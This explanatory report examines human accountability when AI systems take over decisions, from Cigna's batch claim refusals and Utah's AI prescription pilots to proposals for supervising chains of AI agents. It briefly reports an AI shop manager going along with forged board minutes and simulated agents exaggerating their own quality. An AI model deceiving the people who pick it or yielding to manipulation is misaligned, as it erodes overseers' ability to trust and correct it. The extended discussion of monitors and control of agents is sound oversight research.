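British financial regulation comes closest to making people accountable throughout the chain of decisions. Under *Performance of Regulated Activities*, the FCA can also act against employees well below the senior managers if they break its conduct rules. But this does not require a bank to keep people in those jobs. If a model replaces a loan officer, the loan officer's personal duties disappear with the job, and the senior manager above is left to answer for the model.

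Suppose the payroll firm were listed in New York, had an office in Paris and replaced as many people as the law allowed. It would need human directors and two human officers to certify its accounts. If a model made significant decisions about staff in Paris, such as dismissals, the firm would have to provide for human intervention. From December 2027 it would also need someone to oversee that system. No rule in the table would require a person to choose the tip calculator, decide how to handle the waiter at two branches, or approve the finished feature, though other laws might, depending on the product. A mistake in any of these three decisions could cost restaurants far more than a mistaken refusal of a small consumer loan, for which European law may well require a human.

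The difference arises because the EU's rules protect individuals from decisions made about them, whereas a poor product decision mainly harms the firm and the customers who have a contract with it. This partly answers the objection that a firm counts only its own losses when it decides how much accountability it needs, because legislators have stepped in where the person harmed has little bargaining power and might otherwise have no one to complain to.

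Supporters of the full argument can fairly reply that the law sets only a minimum. Until recently nobody needed a rule that a human must choose a company's products, because nothing else could. The absence of such a rule doesn't show that lawmakers considered human judgement unnecessary for that choice. But without such a rule, a firm deciding whether to keep its product owner will usually find no answer in the law.

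The rules also differ in how much judgement they require. The AI Act requires an overseer with the competence and authority to intervene, while a single human director who does very little can satisfy British company law. Even the stricter rules cannot guarantee that the person they require reviews anything, a problem doctors and insurers already face.

### Who has something to lose

The chain-of-command argument depends on people having something to lose, but employees seldom pay for their employer's losses. In the best-known British case, *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurer compensated the father, then successfully sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money. The ruling caused so much unease that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.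 California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur while doing their jobs.

Outside directors of public companies (those who are not also executives) are well protected too. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched 25 years of American cases for *Outside Director Liability* (2006) and found 13 in which outside directors had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Insurance or the company paid in the rest.

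Most managers have only a job and a reputation to lose, which weakens the claim that they bear the economic consequences of their decisions. But losing a job that pays $180,000 a year is still a serious penalty, even if the mistake cost the firm $10 million. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law works by using a person's self-interest, which an AI lacks.

Some regulators require individuals to bear their own penalties. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, or to insure anyone against them, because it reasons that a penalty does not deter people if somebody else pays it.

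Someone who believes AI will replace managers could answer that an insurer should carry the financial stake instead. An insurer can demand tests, raise premiums or refuse cover, and it sees rare, expensive errors across many firms. If insurers covered AI managers on good terms, a firm might not need a human in the role who has something to lose.

So far many insurers have moved to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause for policies that protect directors and professionals, which would exclude claims based on almost any use of AI. A director whose policy contained that clause would have more to lose personally if the company replaced its managers with models, and so more reason to keep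 some human managers.

Armilla, a start-up, has offered specialist insurance backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025. The policy can cover legal claims and damages when an AI performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time fell to 85%, the policy might pay. But if a chatbot made the same mistake from the start, as Air Canada's may have done, its performance would not have declined, and the company using it might have to bear the loss.

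AI developers accept even less of the risk. In their business terms, the largest ones promise to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but typically not if the customer altered the output, switched off safety filters or knew about the infringement. They do not promise that the output is correct, and they usually limit damages to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. If the payroll firm paid $30,000 a year for an AI manager that made a $10 million mistake, it could probably recover no more than $30,000 from the developer.

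These terms could improve as insurers collect claims data, and a large customer can negotiate better ones. But a policy like Armilla's needs an initial error rate to measure any decline in performance against. An insurer can measure that rate for a chatbot that answers questions about fares by checking its answers against the airline's rules. It would struggle to do so for a model that chooses one feature out of thirty, because it has no such rules to check the choice against.

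## Human sign-off in insurance claims and prescriptions

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing such refusals without opening the patient's file, which kept the sign-off but removed most of the work behind it. Utah plans to remove the sign-off itself in stages for some prescriptions. A company there now has permission to let an AI prescribe acne treatments, with a doctor approving every prescription at first and only a sample later.

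### Refusals in batches of fifty

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. The denial letter had the signature of one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors it employs to review claims. She refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

The software behind these refusals, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), was far simpler than a modern language model. Cigna's staff had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one, and the software compared the codes on each claim with that list. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to its medical directors, who signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

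Company documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims were worth no more than that, so Cigna had paid them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that, so Cigna would have had little reason to refuse these claims if its doctors had needed to read each file.

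Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. At that rate, nobody would have looked again at 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer then read his record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had evidently taken longer than 1.2 seconds, so more time did not guarantee a sensible decision.

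### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim. Cigna also says the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. According to Becker's Payer's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician individually reviews each claim that doesn't match and receives no more than 50 at a time.

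Most of Cigna's public reply is compatible with what ProPublica reported. If the 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims checked, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 94% of them, with no doctor needed. The dispute is about the claims it refused, and Cigna didn't say there how long its doctors spent on them.

Cigna is right that matching codes is not artificial intelligence, though in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) went further and denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm". Because the software is simple, it is easier to see who was deciding. People at Cigna chose which diagnoses justified a vitamin D test, and by the company's count they accepted more than 200. They may have used careful medical judgement, but they could not take account of van Terheyden's aching bones, and the doctor who signed his letter apparently didn't either.

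### What courts and legislators have done

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process kept this promise. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide even if a medical director "pushes the button". Like the European court in the SCHUFA case, the judge considered who or what had determined the outcome. He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the software.

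The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

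State legislators have moved faster. California barred insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four states that passed laws against AI denials in 2025, and Becker's Payer's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws on AI in health insurance. Federal legislation could still override these state laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*.

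The laws differ in how much human judgement they require. Iowa's forbids insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal, and an insurer might argue that a doctor's click satisfies such a rule. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes an Oklahoma proposal that would require human review but not necessarily independent human judgement. Arizona's stricter law requires a health care provider to review each claim independently before the insurer refuses it. From January 2027, Utah will require "independent medical judgment", according to the National Law Review, but only for preauthorisation, when a patient seeks approval before treatment. PxDx checks claims after treatment, so Utah's rule would not cover it.

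### Why a signature can be empty

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from several. Some would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each tries to learn what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

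If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average his proposal is better for her than doing nothing. Her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − her cost of learning

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α is the chance that his favourite is equally good for her. She has the formal authority throughout, since she could refuse anything. But he has the real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. If he always knows the projects and she learns enough about one in five, he effectively makes 80% of the decisions.

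Software like PxDx always has a proposal, so e is 1 and the doctor's share of real authority is E, the share of claims she knows enough about to disagree with. At 1.2 seconds a claim, E is close to zero. Anyone who lacks the time or information to disagree has only formal authority, whatever their rank or qualifications.

In this model, a boss can still sensibly approve a subordinate's proposal without looking at it if α is high and learning about the proposal takes a lot of effort. But α measures how well a proposal serves the person approving it, or her employer. At Cigna, a refusal that suits the insurer or its clients may not suit the patient, who has no part in the exchange.

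Aghion and Tirole also found a reason for a boss to hold back even when she could learn more: a subordinate whom she often overrules has less incentive to investigate projects. Software does not put in less effort when a doctor overrules it, so with an AI subordinate the main remaining argument for limited review is the time it takes the reviewer.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the AI's work in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months and states that this is not an endorsement. People who suffer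 physical harm can still sue the company under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

| Stage | What the physician does | What the check can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | A wrong treatment, or a rash that isn't acne, before the patient uses anything | Rare errors, and facts the patient never mentioned |
| Patients 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Repeated mistakes, and side effects reported in the meantime | The first harm from each kind of mistake |
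| After patient 500 | Checks a weekly sample | A rise in the error rate, for example after an update to the AI | Most individual errors |

In the first stage, the physician has real as well as formal authority if she has the patient's photographs and answers and enough time to study them. In the second, she can correct a prescription but no longer prevent it. By the third, the AI has the real authority over nearly every patient, and the physician's job is to evaluate the system. Unlike Cigna's arrangement, this one doesn't attribute decisions to a doctor who hasn't considered them.

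The early stages can rule out only fairly common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the first 100 patients would include at least one mistake 63% of the time. If the rate were one in 1,000, the first 100 patients would include a mistake less than 10% of the time, and the first 500 only 39% of the time. A clean record over 100 patients shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%, and a clean record over 500 lowers that limit to about 0.6%.

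Utah's earlier pilot required more checking. An AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Finding no errors in all 1,250 would put the error rate below about 0.24%. The extra checking is defensible because Doctronic's AI handles nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, and a mistake with many of those could do more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream.

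These calculations assume that the physician notices every mistake. If she notices only half, one error found among 100 patients suggests that there were two. Reaching the hundredth patient is therefore not enough reason to relax the checks. Better evidence would come from having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. Adding deliberate errors to the queue, with a safeguard so that no patient receives them, would also help by measuring how many the physicians catch. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so the second stage should last long enough to learn how the first patients fared. A new version of the AI should go back a stage, since the previous version's record may not apply.

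The weekly sample can also be slow to reveal errors. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, one in 200 was wrong, and the physician checked 50. She would have a 22% chance of seeing an error each week. After ten weeks, the chance that she had seen at least one would be 92%, but by then about 50 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

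From January 2027, Utah will require a person's independent judgement to refuse a preauthorisation request, but not to prescribe a drug in the later stages of this pilot. There is some reason for the difference. An insurer can gain by refusing, and a patient who can't afford to pay may go without treatment. Nolla sells acne treatment by the month, so it can gain by prescribing, but the short list limits the harm. The pilot is too new to show whether its AI prescribes as well as a doctor.

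### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

Experiments on doctors suggest that even the first stage may protect less than it seems to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

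| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. That experience came from years of reading mammograms, and later reviewers will have less of it if AI takes over the routine reading.

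Showing clinicians how an AI reached its prediction does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

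Training in AI doesn't fully protect reviewers either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the advice was sound throughout. They scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73% for the others, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower.

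Errors were far more frequent in these experiments than they would be in a good working system. Reviewers who see a mistake once a month may be even less alert than people who see one in every two or three cases. But the participants had no real patients and faced no penalty for being wrong, so the results don't show how a reviewer behaves when she has something to lose.

In an older experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people fly simulated missions with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the aid's failures and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence that accountability improves review. It also suggests that the benefit depends on what people are accountable for. Cigna's medical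 directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which gave them a reason to be fast.

Whether review helps also depends on how good the reviewer is without the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both only where the people were better than the AI. That supports the substitution claim in the long run, because a reviewer's corrections will help less as the AI becomes better than she is. But where people still know more than the AI, removing them would tend to make decisions worse.

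### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also concludes that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty system, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before using an algorithm. His test would also apply to the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act.

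In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company that built it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

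Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. Their names were on the letters, and some later appeared in the press, although executives had designed the process and the legal department had approved it, according to a former official. But the patients sued the company, not the doctors. The doctors also had more choice than the operators at Three Mile Island. The operators were relying on a misleading signal in an emergency, whereas a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds knows she hasn't read them.

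Managers expect to be in the same position if AI starts to act in their name. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers about "manager clone agents", AI doubles trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. The participants wrote and discussed stories about workplaces that used these agents. One manager imagined returning to find that "you've carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". Another doubted that a lifetime of experience would fit into a knowledge base, and expected the double to sometimes say things the manager didn't mean.

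The workers also worried about blame. One expected to "take the fall" if she followed the double's advice and it turned out badly. Another thought a double would give people something to blame, which would let poor managers avoid responsibility. These fears concern imagined situations, but they show how a double could leave the manager and the worker each believing that the other was responsible.

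The participants were most willing to hand over frequent, low-risk approvals that follow rules, such as invoices, expenses and leave. To people at Cigna, claims for vitamin D tests also looked like this kind of approval. One manager proposed agreeing in advance on the range of decisions her double could make, and handling anything outside it herself. This would give her real authority over the exceptions, as long as the double recognised them.

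### What real review requires

People who want humans to stay in the chain can reply that Cigna's failure was a lack of review. *The looming AI risk* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, uses Cigna to argue for keeping middle managers, because in its view a person who only clicks "approve" is not really part of the decision. The article still holds the medical directors morally responsible for clicking. It recommends that companies give managers time to think and real power to override an algorithm, and assess them on the quality of their decisions as well as their speed.

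The reply is partly right. Nobody can learn what careful human judgement adds from a process that left it out, and van Terheyden's outside reviewer shows that it can add something. But Green's objection still applies. If defenders dismiss every failed review as not a real review, no evidence could ever count against them. They need to define real review beforehand and then show that it catches errors. Four conditions follow from the cases and experiments.

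The reviewer needs time to reach her own view. A firm can measure this by comparing how long she spends on each case with how long the same case takes her without the AI.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system she is checking. Cigna's doctors could use the codes on a claim only to check whether the software had applied its list correctly, but they might have learned from the patient's record that the list was wrong for that patient. A second AI used as the reviewer would also need such information, since the automated judge of freelance projects passed bad work that it couldn't inspect properly.

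A reviewer who has a button for refusing may still lack the power to refuse. If each refusal requires a written explanation and each approval only a click, or if refusals hurt her scorecard, she will approve too much. A refusal rate near zero is a warning sign, although it could also mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes. Planting errors in the cases she reviews and checking whether she catches them can help show which explanation is right.

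Finally, she must face a consequence for approving wrongly, and somebody must be able to discover that she did. With 5% of patients appealing, nobody would have discovered most of Cigna's wrong refusals. The consequence must also be similar whether she agrees with the AI or overrules it. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. 50% sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. A doctor who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong.

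Meeting all four conditions for every decision would be expensive, as Muney's figures show. In the payroll firm, a product owner who approves 300 of a model's proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If he instead reviewed a random 30 and let the rest through, he would have 16 minutes for each and could use the errors he found to estimate how many the rest contained. The last stage of Utah's pilot works roughly this way. Sampling suits small choices that the firm can reverse, but it suits the choice of the tip calculator much less well, because the firm makes few choices of that size and waits six months to learn whether each was a mistake.

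## A proposal for delegation through chains of AI agents

A product owner who samples a model's proposals can see the work he is judging, but he sees much less of it if the model splits the job among other agents, which then delegate parts of it to more agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for keeping someone responsible in such chains. It argues that whoever hands over a task must also hand over the authority to do it and settle who will answer for the result. Either party can be a person or an AI, so an agent may also give work to people.

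### From request to finished work

Suppose the payroll firm's director tells a planning agent to fix the tip calculator, which crashes when a shift runs past midnight. The agent first splits the task. It may delegate a piece only if somebody can check the result precisely, a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent splits it again until each part matches an available check, such as an automatic test. It also marks the parts that need a person.

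Next, the planning agent would choose who does each part. Agents and people would bid for the work in a market, and the planning agent would compare their prices, speed and past records. It should not rely on what bidders claim about themselves. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents, three of which greatly exaggerated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claimed score produced work of average quality 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for using independently verified scores. But choosing by claimed score did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation. In a small trial with real models, using verified scores did no better than choosing at random.

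The planning agent then gives the chosen coding agent permission to edit the calculator, but not the tax tables or customers' bank details. If the coding agent hires a helper, it can pass on only the permissions the helper needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar limit, so that a mistake far down the chain can't do more damage than the first agent's permissions allowed.

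While the work continues, the planning agent can monitor only the results or monitor the steps as well, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. The director can't watch agents she didn't hire, so each agent would monitor the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain.

Before the coding agent is paid, somebody has to verify its work. The planning agent can run the tests itself, ask an outside auditor, require a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, or accept the majority vote of several agents. The coding agent also puts down a deposit, which it can lose if the planning agent disputes the work and a panel of people or AIs agrees with it.

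### Who pays when a helper fails

If the helper makes the mistake, the planning agent holds the coding agent liable, and the coding agent seeks compensation from the helper. No agent can excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. In a long chain it can still become hard to tell who is responsible, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for new authority.

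An agent owns nothing, so its operator or an insurer would have to fund that promise. The sample bid in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is for a $5 job with a 50-cent deposit. The figures only illustrate a data format, but a deposit on that scale would not cover a restaurant's tax penalties. AI developers also usually cap their liability at about a year's fees.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, and its user would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. Neither rule covers an authorised decision that turns out badly, so the firm would presumably bear that loss.

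Both approaches depend on a record of who asked whom to do what. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) describes 840 test runs in which teams of agents passed work along chains of different lengths. The teams finished the task every time, but kept a complete record of where the work came from in only 178 runs. A firm that looked only at results might not notice the missing records until something went wrong.

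### How much oversight a task gets

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics, three of which largely determine how closely someone should supervise the work. Verifiability determines whether an automatic check is enough. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, and criticality is how much harm a failure would do. If a reversible task fails, the delegator can give it to another agent, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, the work must stop or a person must step in. The delegator can skip the whole procedure for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, because contracts and checks would take more effort than the work is worth.

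The repair to the tip calculator and a 10% price rise would get very different treatment:

| | Code change with tests | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Tests give a result in minutes | Renewals reveal the effect over a year, mixed with other causes |
| Reversibility | The firm can restore the old version, but must correct any tax returns already filed | The firm can restore the old price, but customers who left may not return |
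| Criticality | Low for a display fault, high for a tax calculation | High, because it affects all revenue |
| Suitable oversight | Automatic tests, plus a person if the change affects tax | A person decides before any customer sees the new price |

Suppose a firm charges 2,000 restaurants $100 a month each and raises the price to $110. It gains $20,000 a month if no restaurants leave, but the gain disappears if 182 do. An agent can check that a list of competitors' prices is accurate and that the billing system charges $110. The price can still be wrong even if every such check passes, because someone has to weigh revenue now against customers lost later. For subjective tasks like this, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to specify what matters and give repeated feedback.

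The firm could try the new price on 200 restaurants first, much as Utah is loosening its supervision of AI prescriptions in stages. That would make the decision easier to check and reverse, but the firm would still have to wait for those restaurants to renew or leave.

An experiment supports treating code differently from other work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make ten edits to documents from 52 fields and reverse each one, which should have restored the original. The three best models lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98%. Models released since then may lose less.

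### Instructions that nobody questions

In 1938 Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that an employee carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents. An agent's safety training and standing instructions set the limits of its zone, and it complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

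This becomes more dangerous as a chain gets longer. Suppose the director asks for more revenue from restaurants without driving away the small ones. The planning agent shortens this to "raise revenue from restaurants", a pricing agent chooses 10% for every restaurant, and a billing agent applies it. Each agent followed an instruction that looked harmless, but the condition about small restaurants was lost. Tests can catch a similar omission in code if whoever wrote them saw the original request.

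Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though perhaps not always at the right moments. An agent must also persist with a sensible objection, which Project Vend's AI manager failed to do over the forged board minutes.

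### Where a human check adds most

Suppose a request passes through four handovers, and each has a 95% chance of preserving what the director wanted. If errors are independent, about 81% of tasks (0.95⁴) will still match what the director wanted after the last handover. The table compares ways of catching errors in the other 19%, assuming that someone corrects every error a check finds.

| Checks | Tasks still wrong |
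|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| One final check that catches 80% of errors | 3.7% |
| The same check after every handover | 3.9% |
| A final check that cannot see half the errors and catches 80% of the others | 11.1% |
| That limited check, plus a person who catches 80% of the errors it cannot see | 3.7% |
| That limited check, plus a person who catches 80% of the visible errors it missed | 9.6% |

Checking every handover takes four times as many checks as checking once at the end and leaves slightly more errors, which is a reason not to put a person at every link. Early checks can still save money by stopping agents from building on a mistake. What the person can see makes a larger difference than how often she checks. A person's review removes five times as many errors when it covers what the automatic check can't detect as when it repeats that check.

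In the pricing example, a final checker who knows only the shortened request can't tell that a condition is missing, but the director can if she compares the plan with what she asked for. Her judgement is therefore most useful when she sets the goal, when she approves the plan, and before any step that the firm can't undo.

Evidence from Claude Code supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of these requests, while an automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

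The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But its ordinary users also approve 97% of permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Some may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds, but people seem to consider plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

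Real handovers don't lose information as evenly as the calculation assumes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested chains of eight agents in game-like worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. By the end, a chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four attempts. Changing agents did no harm if the new one received the full record, and most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Where the loss was greatest, letting each agent consult the full record when writing its note recovered 70% to 82% of the loss without making the notes longer.

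When signed reports pass from agent to agent, a supervisor who receives only a report about another report may miss what she most needs to know. She should also have the original request and the full record.

A shorter chain can be better still. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that delegating parts of a search to other agents brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Distorted requests repeatedly caused failures. When a question required information that the delegating model didn't have, the model often did much better by using the search tools itself.

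### Whether people can leave the chain

The framework is compatible with the claim that AI will replace managers. An agent could split up work, choose workers, monitor them and pay them, which covers much of a manager's job. But Tomašev and colleagues assume, without showing, that an agent can do these things well. Their rules would also hand work to agents most readily when the results can be verified, so people would keep making many product decisions for longer than they would keep writing code.

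Someone must also set the chain's goals. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that management sets a company's goals, while a user or provider sets those of an agent system. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal, for whom an agent acts, from the owner, who can shut it down. If the payroll firm were the principal and a software supplier the owner, the firm could withdraw the agent's authority over prices, and the supplier could shut the agent down. Ferreira argues that every agent, however independently it works, needs an identifiable owner who can do this.

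Tomašev and colleagues therefore reject the strong chain-of-command argument, which puts a person at every link, but they keep people at the top and at critical decisions. They also warn against adding a person just to take the blame. They leave open who judges the stakes of each decision, since the planning agent itself may mark the parts that need a person. Companies and professions could set some limits beforehand, such as forbidding agents to change prices, but a rule like that would miss consequential choices that look trivial.

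Another reason to keep people at some of the lower links is that someone who sees only rare, difficult cases loses the practice needed to judge them, and junior staff never get it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people work that an agent could do more cheaply, so that they keep their skills. A firm that considers only short-term costs would have little reason to do this.

### Objections and early tests

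*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how even selective review becomes a formality if decisions arrive much faster than a person can check them. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

One reply is that few actions need a person. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible. If the payroll firm's agents took 3,000 actions a day and the same share were irreversible, a reviewer would have 24 to consider, which would take 6.4 hours at 16 minutes each. However, the estimate may be too low, because Anthropic had Claude classify each action separately, and a price rise might look like a database edit that anyone could undo.

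Experienced users of Claude Code supervise it in another way. They let it work without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupt it more often. This works when the user can see a mistake developing. Across Anthropic's wider service for developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so they don't yet concentrate on the work that most needs judgement.

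Interrupting an agent doesn't help with a price rise whose effects appear a year later. Under the proposal, payment goes through unless the delegator objects within a set period. An error found later damages the agent's reputation, but the agent may owe nothing. Its developer may have replaced the model by then, so this damage would matter little. The firm could hold the deposit for a year, though bidders would probably charge more for tying up their money. A product owner who expects to be in the same job next year already has a reason to care about the result.

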